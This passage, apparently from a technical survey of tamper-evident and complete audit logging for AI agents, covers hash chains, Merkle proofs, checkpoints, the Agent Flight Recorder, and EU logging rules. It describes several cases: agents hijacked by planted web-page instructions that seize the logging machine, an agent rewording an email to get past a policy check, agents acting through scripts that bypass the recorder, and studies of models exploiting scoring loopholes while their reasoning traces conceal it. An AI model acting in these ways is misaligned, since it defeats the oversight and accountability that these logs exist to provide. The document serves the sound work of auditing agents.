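3. Compute the next key, `A_(j+1) = hash(A_j)`, and erase `A_j`.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key `A_501`. The intruder cannot run the hash function backwards to get `A_500`, and so cannot make valid tags for altered versions of the first 500 entries. The trusted machine can check all 500 entries because it has `A_0` and can compute every later key from it.

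Entries written after the break-in have no protection, since the intruder then holds every key that the machine will use. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect these entries while the log stays on the compromised machine. For an AI agent, the break-in may come in the middle of a run. If instructions planted in a web page lead an agent with a shell to take over the logging machine at entry 500, the first 500 entries are still good evidence, but the agent or the attacker controls what the later ones contain. The reviewer has to use other evidence to work out when the takeover happened.

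The scheme also depends on the machine erasing its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey mainly considered an uncompromised machine that an intruder captures later, and in that case the assumption is reasonable. But a company that has controlled the machine from the start could keep a copy of `A_0` and rewrite the log at any time. The changing keys therefore give a reviewer much less protection against the company than they give the company against intruders.

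Ma and Tsudik found two further weaknesses. First, an intruder can still cut off the end of the log, because the tags on the remaining entries are valid. The trusted machine would notice only if it knew how many entries to expect, and most programs write entries at irregular intervals. Second, a reviewer may ask the trusted machine to check only the last tag. In that case, the intruder who arrived after entry 500 can rewrite entry 480, recompute the plain hashes that follow it, and make valid tags from entry 501 onwards, so the last tag passes. The tags on entries 480 to 500 no longer match, but the reviewer would discover this only by having them checked one by one.

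Their solution to the first weakness is to fold every new tag into a single running tag and erase the separate ones. To remove the last twenty entries undetected, an intruder would need the running tag from twenty entries ago, which the machine has overwritten, though an old backup might still contain it. The logging program syslog-ng puts this idea into practice. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes its use of a separate key for each entry and a code over the whole archive, kept in its own file to reveal truncation.

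### Proving that one entry belongs to a large log

Sometimes a reviewer needs to check only one entry, because the log is huge or the rest of it concerns other people. With a hash chain, the reviewer has to recompute every hash between that entry and a later checkpoint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving a random entry's place in a log of 80 million entries could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain. The paper's prototype, which used a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

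To build a Merkle tree over eight entries, the writer hashes each entry, joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. Repeating the pairing and hashing gives two hashes, then one, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root.

Suppose a reviewer has the root from a checkpoint and wants to verify entry 3. The log's holder gives her the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She then makes three calculations:

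1. Hash entry 3, join the result to the hash of entry 4, and hash the pair.
2. Join this to the hash for entries 1 and 2, and hash again.
3. Join this to the hash for entries 5 to 8, hash once more, and compare the result with the root.

If they match, entry 3 is in the log that the checkpoint summarised, and she did not need to read the other seven entries. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so sixteen entries need four hashes and 100,000 need about 17. The method also needs little computing power. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a system for small networked devices that handled more than 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 megabytes of memory for a log of 100,000.

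An inclusion proof ties the entry to one particular root. The holder may have removed other entries before computing that root, or may have given somebody else a different one.

### Consistency proofs and forked logs

Reviewers often see a log more than once. Suppose an auditor receives a root in March, when the log has three entries, and another in April, when it has seven. She wants to check, without rereading the entries, whether the April log still begins with the same three.

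Crosby and Wallach showed how the log's holder can prove this with a few hashes. The auditor needs five here: the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, the hash of entry 3, the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6, and the hash of entry 7. She recomputes the March root from the first two, treating the empty places in the tree as blanks, and the April root from all five. If both match the roots she already holds, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first three entries. Crosby and Wallach call this an incremental proof, but it is now better known as a consistency proof. Like an inclusion proof, it grows only slightly each time the log doubles.

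Consistency proofs matter most when the holder keeps two versions of the log. Suppose the firm wants to hide the email that its agent sent to a press address on 6 March. It shows the auditor a log without that email, and shows a journalist's lawyer, who already knows about the email, a log that includes it. The logs are identical up to 5 March and differ after that, but each has a valid chain, tree and signatures. This is called a fork, and neither the auditor nor the lawyer can detect it alone. If they compare the roots for the same number of entries, the roots will differ. If one log is longer, they can ask the firm for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the firm cannot give.

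Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who submits an entry to immediately send the auditors the signed root they get in return, and the auditors to compare the roots they receive. Alternatively, the holder can publish its roots where everyone can see them. At least one auditor has to be honest. If the holder knows that nobody will audit a root, it can tamper with the entries under that root unnoticed, so they don't consider a log tamper-evident without frequent audits.

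This works well for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone may read those logs, so many people can compare roots. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same method to the actions of AI agents on a computer. But agents' logs are mostly private, and there may be only one outside reviewer, who has nobody to compare roots with. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifying conversations with language models, addresses the privacy problem by comparing roots mainly among one user's devices. This would expose a provider that showed different histories on a user's phone and laptop, but it does little to help an outside investigator.

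Conversations also fork for legitimate reasons. A user may edit an earlier message and continue from there, which leaves two branches with a shared beginning. Software that logs conversations therefore has to distinguish permitted branches from forged ones, whereas two incompatible histories in a certificate log usually mean misconduct. To make this distinction, *VCT* records the latest hash of every branch and checks that each change follows the conversation's rules. The same difficulty arises when an agent retries a task from a saved state.

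### Where to lodge a checkpoint

A checkpoint is useful only if the log's holder cannot replace it. There are four common places to put one.

| Place | What the reviewer relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The store really prevents changes and deletion | The operator often runs or rents the store |
| Timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | It will also timestamp a second, conflicting history |
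| Transparency log | The log's operator, and people who watch it | The parties have to agree on a log beforehand |
| Public blockchain | The chain stays available, and a known account belongs to the operator | Fees, and dependence on the network |

A timestamp shows that a version of a log existed by a given time, which is often what a reviewer most needs to establish, but it does not show that no other version exists. A timestamping authority signs any hash it receives and does not need to know what the hash represents, so an operator with two versions of its log can get a genuine timestamp for each and later show only the convenient one. To detect the other version, a reviewer needs a list of the operator's checkpoints kept where the operator cannot edit it, such as in a transparency log or on a blockchain.

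Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare the options by what the parties to a dispute must agree on in advance. They consider write-once storage enough for a company's internal audit. A transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if two companies have already chosen an auditor. They recommend a blockchain for companies that never agreed on a neutral party, which is likely when one firm's agent has harmed a stranger.

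Their claim that a blockchain needs no prior agreement holds only for where the checkpoint is posted. As they acknowledge, a reviewer must also know which blockchain account and which contract (the small program that stores the hashes) belong to the operator. The operator announces these separately, for instance in a signed statement. If one account posts two different roots for the same stretch of log, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct. An operator could still keep a second history under a secret second account, and the reviewer would have to rely on the announcement to know which account was the real one.

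Wherever an operator lodges a checkpoint, it protects only what the log contained at that time. An operator who suspects trouble may delay the next one. To catch this, someone has to know when checkpoints are due and watch for them.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built these parts into a working recorder for AI agents and in September 2026 published measurements of what each part adds. The recorder intercepts every tool call and writes an event with eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. It stores the full content separately, and the hash chain covers a short record that contains the content's hash.

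After every hundred events, in the standard setting, the recorder closes a batch and builds a Merkle tree over it. If `M_t` is the root of the tree for batch t, the recorder computes

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

where `H` is a hash function and `R_(t-1)` is the result for the previous batch. The first batch uses a string of zeros instead. The recorder then sends `R_t`, which is 32 bytes long, to a public blockchain, together with a pointer to the previous result. None of the log's content goes there. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next `R_t` no longer matches anything that precedes it.

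For the evaluation, the team compared five configurations, each of which adds one part to the one before:

- *Baseline* is plain text logging.
- *Schema* adds the eight fields, in a fixed binary format.
- *Chain* adds the hash chain.
- *Merkle* adds the batches and trees.
- *Full* adds the blockchain.

They then attacked a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions: eight spread through the interior, plus the last two events.

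| Attack | Baseline and Schema | Chain | Merkle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain misses edits and deletions at one position in ten, always the last event, because no later event contains its hash. The Merkle tree catches these changes because the recorder has already sealed the last event's hash in a batch. Only the full configuration detects forks, since each branch is valid by itself. The checker finds a fork by comparing the fork's roots with those already lodged for the original branch.

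The 100% in the Merkle column comes from tests in which the attacker changed an event but left the sealed hashes alone. An intruder who controlled the machine could rebuild the tree as easily as the chain, and only a root held elsewhere would reveal the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that, after a break-in, detecting that the end of the log has been cut off requires a copy on another machine. They did not compare their design with signed checkpoints or timestamps, so the results show that a blockchain adds fork detection to their design, but not that it works better than these cheaper options.

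The recorder is fast enough for most purposes. The full configuration took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, although the paper describes them as additions. Plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full configuration added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Closing a batch takes longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder builds and signs a transaction. On five real runs of a coding agent, totaling 38 events, the full configuration added about 14 microseconds per event. A tool call that reads a file or contacts a server usually takes far longer than any of these recording steps.

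The operator's main choice is how often to record a root on the blockchain. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer events exposed but cost more. The team measured how much computation each transaction needed on a test network, then projected the fees for the main Ethereum blockchain and for a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per batch | Exposed period at one event a second | Cheaper network, per 100,000 events | Main Ethereum chain, per 100,000 events |
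|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Fees vary widely, so these prices are illustrative. On the cheaper network, lodging a root every ten events costs about 0.02 cents per event. But an agent that works in bursts can do a lot in ten seconds, and the most recent events are the exposed ones.

Completeness is an explicit non-goal of the design. The recorder protects only the events that reach it, so an action that bypasses it is not recorded. The links between batches can reveal a missing batch, but not an event that was never added to one.

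### What tamper tests can and cannot show

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain in a similar way. The log in question holds signed decisions by people on whether an agent that has halted may resume. Fernandez took ten-entry logs and altered them by five methods, a hundred times each:

- changing a field in a middle entry;
- deleting a middle entry;
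- swapping the first two entries;
- replacing a tag with random characters;
- forging the first entry's tag and copying the forgery into the second entry, so that the link between them looked intact.

The checker caught all 500 alterations. The last method would defeat a checker that only compared each stored link with the tag before it, but this checker also recomputes every tag with the key, which the attacker did not have.

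Mathematically, a correct program should score perfectly. If it catches one deleted middle entry, it will catch the next 99 too, so the 500 trials are closer to five tests than to 500. They are good evidence that the checker has no obvious bug, but little evidence of how often it would catch tampering in practice, which depends on whether the attacker has the key and whether anyone runs the check. Fernandez did not test an attacker with a stolen key, who could have recomputed every tag, or the deletion of entries from the end. The paper states that any deletion breaks the chain, but deleting the last entry would leave a shorter chain that passes unless someone had recorded the number of entries elsewhere.

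dos Santos proposes a more demanding set of tests, which includes cutting the log short and rebuilding the entire chain. He expects a system to detect the rebuilt chain only if it lodges hashes outside. Even a system that passed every one of these tests could hold a valid chain over a false log, like the one Dai and colleagues made from aider's invented sentences.

### Order and time

A hash chain fixes the order in which the harness wrote its entries, which can differ from the order in which events happened. Many agents make several tool calls at once. Suppose an agent starts a file search and a database query at about the same time, and the query finishes first. A harness that writes an entry when each call returns will put the query first, even if the search started earlier. A reviewer might then wrongly conclude that the result of the query prompted the search.

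Bindschaedler and colleagues pass all events through a single writer, which numbers them in sequence. The numbering makes gaps visible and gives every event a definite place. Events from calls that ran at the same time can also share a group tag, so reviewers know that the order of these events in the log doesn't show which caused which.

Clock times are weaker evidence than counters, because clocks drift and an operator can set them. Some systems reject entries whose time is too far from the checker's own clock. In one of Fernandez's tests, where the limit was 300 seconds, the checker accepted every entry that was 299 seconds off and rejected every one that was 301 seconds off. The program works as intended, but a time can be almost five minutes wrong and still pass. With the firm's email, the approval came three seconds before the agent's entry, so this kind of check could not show which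 was first.

A time limit doesn't prevent a signed decision from being reused either. When Fernandez submitted the same signed decision 1,000 times within the permitted period, the checker accepted all 1,000. Once it kept a list of the identifiers it had already received, it accepted one and rejected 999. Without such a list, a log might show a thousand approvals when a person gave only one.

Linking one log to another gives firmer evidence of the order of events. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines exchange their latest chain values and write them into each other's logs. Suppose the firm's harness had copied the hash of the authorization server's approval entry into its own 10:02:14 entry. If nobody could predict the approval's exact content, the harness could not have obtained that hash before the approval existed, so the approval must have come first, regardless of the timestamps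 in the two logs. The Agent Flight Recorder supports similar links between agents. When one agent delegates a task to another, a field in the second agent's event holds the hash of the first agent's request.

Outside checkpoints help establish the absolute time at which entries were written. A checkpoint lodged at 11:00 shows that the entries it covers existed by then, but they could be minutes or months old. To show that an entry was not written before a certain time, the entry has to include something that did not exist until then, such as a hash that another log published at 10:00. Together, the hash and the checkpoint show that the entry was written between 10:00 and 11:00, without relying on the harness's clock.

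Programs that write to the same log at the same time can also damage it by accident. Two programs may read the same last hash and each add an entry that follows it, which breaks the chain just as tampering would. The checker in *aiAuthZ* reports the first break and distinguishes a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry and a wrong hash for the entry itself. A wrong link could come from programs writing at the same time, while a wrong hash in an otherwise orderly log suggests that somebody edited the entry.

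Worse, simultaneous writes may cause a log to lose entries altogether. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) had several writers add to an agent's log at once. The log lost 9.66% of entries with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, although nobody had attacked it. Jing then added a file lock, which makes each writer wait its turn, and forced each entry to disk before the next was written. The losses fell to zero in all five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The original tests had also left twelve damaged lines. The software skipped these without warning when it read the log, so an operator would have to count them separately to learn that anything was missing.

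## Completeness: which events and details an AI log must hold

A log can pass every integrity check and still be useless to a reviewer, because the harness may not have recorded the disputed event or may have left out the detail that matters. Even a full entry is little help if nobody can understand it a year later.

### Three kinds of gap

A log is missing an entry when it has no record of an event. For example, if the firm's harness crashes just after the mail gateway accepts an email, the email goes out but the log doesn't record it. An entry is missing a field when it leaves out a detail of the event, such as when it shows the time `send_email` ran but not the recipient.

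Missing context is harder to notice because the entry looks complete. It might show that the email passed "policy 7", but a reviewer cannot tell what the check covered if nobody kept the text of policy 7 as it stood on 4 March. The same command to delete a database table may be routine on a test system and a disaster on a live one, so Bindschaedler and colleagues log which kind of system the agent was working in.

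*Auditable Agents* proposes separate measures for missing entries and missing fields. The action coverage rate is the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that a reviewer can recover for each logged action. Suppose an agent sent ten emails and the log has entries for nine, each with the time, sender and attachment but not the required recipient. Coverage is 90% and fidelity is 75%, yet a reviewer could not use the log to settle disputes about who received a document. Calculating the coverage rate also requires another source to show that the agent sent ten emails.

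The paper also gives a short proof about missing fields. A program can check a rule such as "every email to an outside address needs prior approval" only if the log contains the fields needed to check it. If one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry, compliance with the rule is undecidable, however many entries the log holds. *Auditable Agents* calls this "not a deep result", and it is close to true by definition. But it suggests a sensible way to design a log, by writing down the rules first and then logging the fields that each rule needs.

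Even a complete entry for an action can mislead if the entries around it are missing. In another example from the paper, an auditor can see that an agent queried customer records and sent an email. A policy check had blocked the agent's first version of the email, and a person approved the second version after the agent changed the text. Without entries for these steps, the auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check. A missing approval entry could also mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody logged the approval. Entries that mark the start and end of each stage might resolve this ambiguity, but *Auditable Agents* treats it as an open problem.

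### What it takes to reconstruct one action

Suppose the 4 March email went to a competitor's lawyer with a confidential draft attached. A reviewer needs eight details to find out how this happened.

| Detail | What a reviewer could not answer without it |
|---|---|
| Input the model saw | Did Alvarez ask for this recipient, or did the address come from a document in the folder? |
| Model and tool versions | Was this the setup that the firm had tested? |
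| Proposed action, with exact arguments | Did the model choose the lawyer's address and the draft? |
| Policy check | Did the rule on outside recipients run, and in which version? |
| Approval | Who approved the email, and what did they see when they did? |
| Command executed | Did the tool run with the arguments that the model proposed? |
| Effect | Did the gateway accept the message, reject it or return an error? |
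| Link to the parent task | Which request, from which person or agent, was this email meant to fulfil? |

The recorded input has to be the exact text the model received, including its standing instructions, tool descriptions and any documents it had read. If one of those documents contained the lawyer's address and an instruction to write to it, a reviewer who saw only Alvarez's request could not explain the agent's choice. Keeping all this text takes a lot of space, because each call to the model repeats most of the previous one. Bindschaedler and colleagues log which sources the agent retrieved and a hash of each, but somebody still has to keep the documents themselves.

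An AI log should record both the action the model proposed and the command the system executed, even though the two usually match. For example, a mail tool might expand the address `legal-team` into forty people. A reviewer who saw only the proposal would not know who they were, and might blame the model for choosing them if the log held only the command.

A log should record the prompt shown to an approver as well as the approver's name and the time, because someone who saw only a file name has not knowingly approved the file's recipient. The Agent Flight Recorder's format includes this prompt. It also calls for the response, error or change of state that an action produced, rather than the agent's interpretation of it.

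Blocked attempts belong in the log too. *Auditable Agents* describes Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and records whether it allowed the call, blocked it or held it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model often takes to reply. Its records include the full arguments and the output, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind a call.

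Separate, named fields also make details easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. A text search for policy checks in a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search on the right field returned only the relevant entry. The size of the gap means little, because the team wrote both the failures and the questions, and an established audit tool would have done better than plain text search. But an investigator with thousands of entries to read would still prefer the fields.

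### What current schemes ask for

A simple test of a logging scheme is whether it requires the recipient's address. The Agent Flight Recorder does, because it stores the exact arguments of every call. OpenTelemetry's conventions don't, because they make logging message content optional. *Auditable Agents*, which sets out measures rather than a format, requires the address if one of the operator's rules depends on it.

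*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an audit trail that covers a much longer period, from a model's training data through fine-tuning, evaluation and deployment to later incidents. In one scenario, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which version was live that day, which prompt templates it used and who had approved the release. In many organisations, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

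The proposed remedy is to record a shared set of fields for every event, including the time, the actor, the event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Approvals and waivers get their own entries, with the person responsible and the reasons. Particular sectors can add stricter rules, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

Such a trail could supply context that the harness's log lacks, such as who approved `doc-agent/2.4.1` and for what purpose. It might well omit the recipient, because Ojewale and colleagues leave the details of each event to a free-form field, and their demonstration software logs requests and responses as hashes, with an optional short preview. Fuller logs can be kept elsewhere under tighter access controls. This protects privacy, but a reviewer then depends on somebody having kept them. *Auditable Agents* also points out that the scheme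 tracks a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's run, and has no event types for tool calls, retries or handovers between agents. A firm could sensibly use both kinds of log.

Two formal standards are also in preparation: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that refers to it. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out in May 2026 for enquiry, a consultation among national standards bodies. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international text had reached its final draft by June, but neither standard was finished then. The European standard matters more legally because, once it is final and officially recognised, a provider that follows it can be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the EU's AI Act.

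VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. That draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. It covers failures in the most detail, listing error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks, escalation and recovery steps. These entries could help a reviewer spot a case like the reworded email. But the draft does not require a fixed set of fields, so two firms could probably both follow it even if only one logged the recipient.

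### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rule, Article 12, covers only high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. An assistant that emails documents would usually fall outside it. The current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must serve three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and letting the organisations that use it monitor its operation. For most of these systems, Article 12 does not name any fields, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant to these purposes.

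Remote biometric identification is the exception. This covers systems such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Their logs must contain at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the results.

The list is useful in a dispute over a false match. If the police stop the wrong person, an investigator can find the image and database behind the match and question whoever checked it. The Act normally requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so the log in these cases may contain fewer names. The list is much less useful for missed matches, because it does not cover images that matched nobody. It also leaves out the system's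 version and the similarity score, without which an investigator may be unable to explain why a borderline face counted as a match. The broader duty in Article 12 might cover these details, but does not mention them.

High-risk systems were due to meet these requirements from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

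| Type of system | When Article 12 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if they were on the market earlier and have not changed |

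The exemption for existing systems covers a type and model of system, not just the copies already sold. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool to a private company in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without adding the logs.

### Should a log include the model's reasoning?

The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to log reasoning traces, but Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave them out. They argue that traces are not stable across model providers and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging them.

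Instability is the weakest argument against keeping reasoning traces, because a log only has to preserve what one model generated on one occasion, even if variation makes traces hard to compare across systems. Privacy is a better reason for caution. An agent that reads a folder of documents may copy passwords or medical details into its reasoning, even if none of them reach the final email. Still, an operator can encrypt the traces or store them separately instead of discarding them. A contractual ban leaves the operator fewer options. Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, so each entry should record whether the trace is full, summarised or withheld.

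A reviewer who obtains a model's reasoning trace has to decide how far to trust it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained a model on six tasks that each had a scoring loophole. The model learned to exploit the loopholes on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six tasks its traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

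These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Hints are also a severe test, because a model can follow one without writing anything about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without written reasoning.

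A trace is therefore better evidence of how an agent worked through a complicated plan than of why it picked one address over another. What a trace includes is also better evidence than what it leaves out. A plan in the trace to reword an email so that it passes the policy check gives the reviewer a strong lead, but the document with the lawyer's address may have influenced the model even if the trace doesn't mention it.

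The logged input is more useful for tracing that kind of influence. In one synthetic scenario, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a malicious document and followed its effects through the logged sources and the links between events, without any reasoning traces. But these links show only what the agent had read before it acted. Ojewale and colleagues say that audit trails in general establish the order of events but not that one caused another.

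### Why a rerun does not replace a missing entry

If the log lacks the model's reply, an investigator who sends the same request again may well get a different one, because models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences, which can depend on what other requests the server is handling, may change which word the model chooses, and an agent's later steps then build on that difference.

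The model may also have changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, warns that providers change a model's weights and the way they route requests without notice. Somebody may also have edited the documents in Alvarez's folder since March. And a rerun with working tools could send the confidential draft a second time, so an investigator has to replace the mail service with an imitation, which may respond differently.

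Rerunning the agent in a perfect copy of the original setup would still give only a probability. Suppose the agent sends the draft to the lawyer in 5% of runs. The chance that it doesn't do so in any of twenty reruns is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An investigator who saw twenty harmless reruns would have little reason to conclude that the agent had not sent the email. If one of the reruns did produce it, she would know that the agent could make the mistake, but not that it had made it on 4 March.

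Engineers also use "replay" to mean feeding a run's stored replies and tool results back through the harness. This is a good way to find bugs in the harness, but it works only if the log contains those replies and results.

An investigator can sometimes work out which agent wrote a text that survives outside the log. *Auditable Agents* reports on implicit execution tracing, which subtly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern that somebody with the key can detect later. With teams of four to six agents, it attributed about 82–87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed only 22–24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The operator has to build the tracing in before the run, and it can't show whether anyone approved the email.

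### How entries get lost

Logs lose entries even when nobody is trying to hide anything. One cause is the damage from simultaneous writes that Jing measured. Another is sampling, because monitoring software often keeps only a fraction of its data to save money. If it keeps one run in ten, a reviewer has a 10% chance of finding the disputed one. If it drops individual entries rather than whole runs, it leaves incomplete records. When an action has eight entries and each has a 90% chance of surviving, the full set survives only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8). Sampling is fine for measuring average response times, but operators should keep every entry for actions such as sending emails or making payments.

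Size limits can leave logged fields incomplete. If a web page is too long for its field, the software may cut off the end, where an attacker could have placed an instruction. Logging the original length and a hash of the full text would at least let a reviewer detect that text is missing.

Crashes tend to destroy the most recent entries, because monitoring software often holds entries in memory and sends them in batches. OpenTelemetry's standard batch processor sends them every five seconds by default, holds at most 2,048, and drops any that arrive while it is full. A harness can lose fewer entries by saving one to disk before it runs a tool and another afterwards. If it crashes between the two while sending an email, for example, the reviewer finds an attempt without a result and knows that the email may or may not have gone out.

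Resets can remove much more. Many agents run in a temporary container, and when the operator deletes it at the end of the task, any log files inside are deleted too. Records can also be lost during a run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness may replace the earlier conversation with a summary. If the harness saves only the current conversation, the summary overwrites the original, and the reviewer has only a model's account of the first few hours.

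Some actions are missing from the log because they happen outside what the harness records. An agent with a shell can write a script that sends twenty emails and run it with one command. The harness then logs the command but not the emails. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder also misses such actions. As future work, they suggest running the program that handles tool calls on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, so that an operator could not switch off the recording undetected. *NovaFabric* instead emphasises network traffic over a framework's own logs. A network record could show that the script had contacted a mail server, though encryption would probably hide the recipients.

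## Completeness: checking a log against a second record

Suppose the firm's agent sends four emails and its harness logs only three. The log file could be identical to the one it would have produced if the agent had sent only those three, so any check run on the file alone would give the same result in both cases. This is true even of signatures, hash chains and checkpoints, as Zhao proves formally. A careless omission may leave a hint, such as a tool result with no matching call or a jump in the numbering. But a harness that never writes an entry usually doesn't assign it a number either, so the numbering shows no gap.

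The reviewer therefore needs a second record, an account of the same events by a party or program that the log's writer does not control. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a server that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and adds each decision to a hash chain. The test client kept its own list of the answers it received. Shaw set the server's database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, seven decisions that the client had received disappeared from the chain, yet every chain still verified, and only the client's list revealed the loss. With the database's safer default setting, no decision that the client had received went missing in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault.

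### Points that every agent must pass

An agent has to call its model to decide what to do and go through some other program to act. An operator can put a recorder at any of these points, as long as the harness cannot edit what the recorder writes.

| Point | What a recorder there can log | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Every request and reply, including the tool calls that the model asked for | Whether a tool ran, and what it changed |
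| Mail or network gateway | Time, account and destination; for email, usually the recipients and attachments | Work on local files, and the content of encrypted traffic |
| The tool's own server | The call as it arrived, the account and the result | Calls to other tools |
| Operating system | Programs started, how they ended, and files changed | The reason for any of it |

Logs recorded at different points in a system complement each other. When an agent sends twenty emails from a single script, a recorder at the model interface logs the script, while the mail gateway logs the twenty messages and their recipients.

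*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to an agent's memory, and delegation of tasks. The last three matter when several agents work together, because one agent can influence another without using any outside tool. Each recorder numbers the events it handles, so removing an entry later leaves a gap in the numbering. This protects only the channels that have a recorder, so the paper also proposes that operators publish, before the system starts, a signed list of the channels they record and those they know they don't. A reviewer could then distinguish an event that nobody had arranged to log from an entry that has gone missing. The proposal is so far only a design.

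### Reconciling four gateway entries with three log entries

Suppose the mail gateway logged four messages from the agent's account on 9 March, while the agent's own log has three `send_email` entries. The reviewer matches entries in the two logs by recipient, file hash (shortened here to two characters) and approximate time.

| Gateway entry | Agent's log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:12:40, partner firm, file `4f` | 09:12:39, partner firm, file `4f` | Match |
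| 09:30:05, outside counsel, file `9a` | 09:30:04, outside counsel, file `9a` | Match |
| 10:17:22, private address, file `9a` | None | Possible omission |
| 11:48:51, supplier, file `c2` | None | Possible omission |
| None | 11:02:10, compliance team, file `d7` | Possible fabrication |

The log lacks two emails that the gateway handled and has one that the gateway never handled, so the totals differ by only one. The reviewer finds the missing emails by looking for each gateway entry in the log, but she finds the extra one only by looking for each log entry in the gateway's record. That extra entry could matter a great deal if the firm later relies on it to show that its agent had warned the compliance team. Either check would reveal a rewritten entry. If the harness had logged the supplier's email with a different file, neither record's version would have a match in the other.

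None of these differences proves misconduct. The compliance team works inside the firm, and internal mail may never pass through the gateway. The harness may have crashed just after the supplier's email went out. Another agent may have used the same account to write to the private address.

The two records may also count different things. Shaw's server logged 287 requests that the client never got an answer to, and 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client had stopped waiting. An agent set to refuse any call without a timely answer would not have made these calls. A reviewer who treated every logged decision as an action would wrongly conclude that the agent's own log omitted thousands of actions.

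### The Hearsay study

Dai and colleagues tested reconciliation on working coding agents in their Hearsay study, which they posted in September 2026 and extended in November. Five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) ran fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real products, such as a "dry run" option that changes data anyway. Six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs from open-source projects. Each harness tried each task twice, for up to seven minutes. The team did three sets of runs, each with a model from a different vendor:

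- 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5;
- 140 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro;
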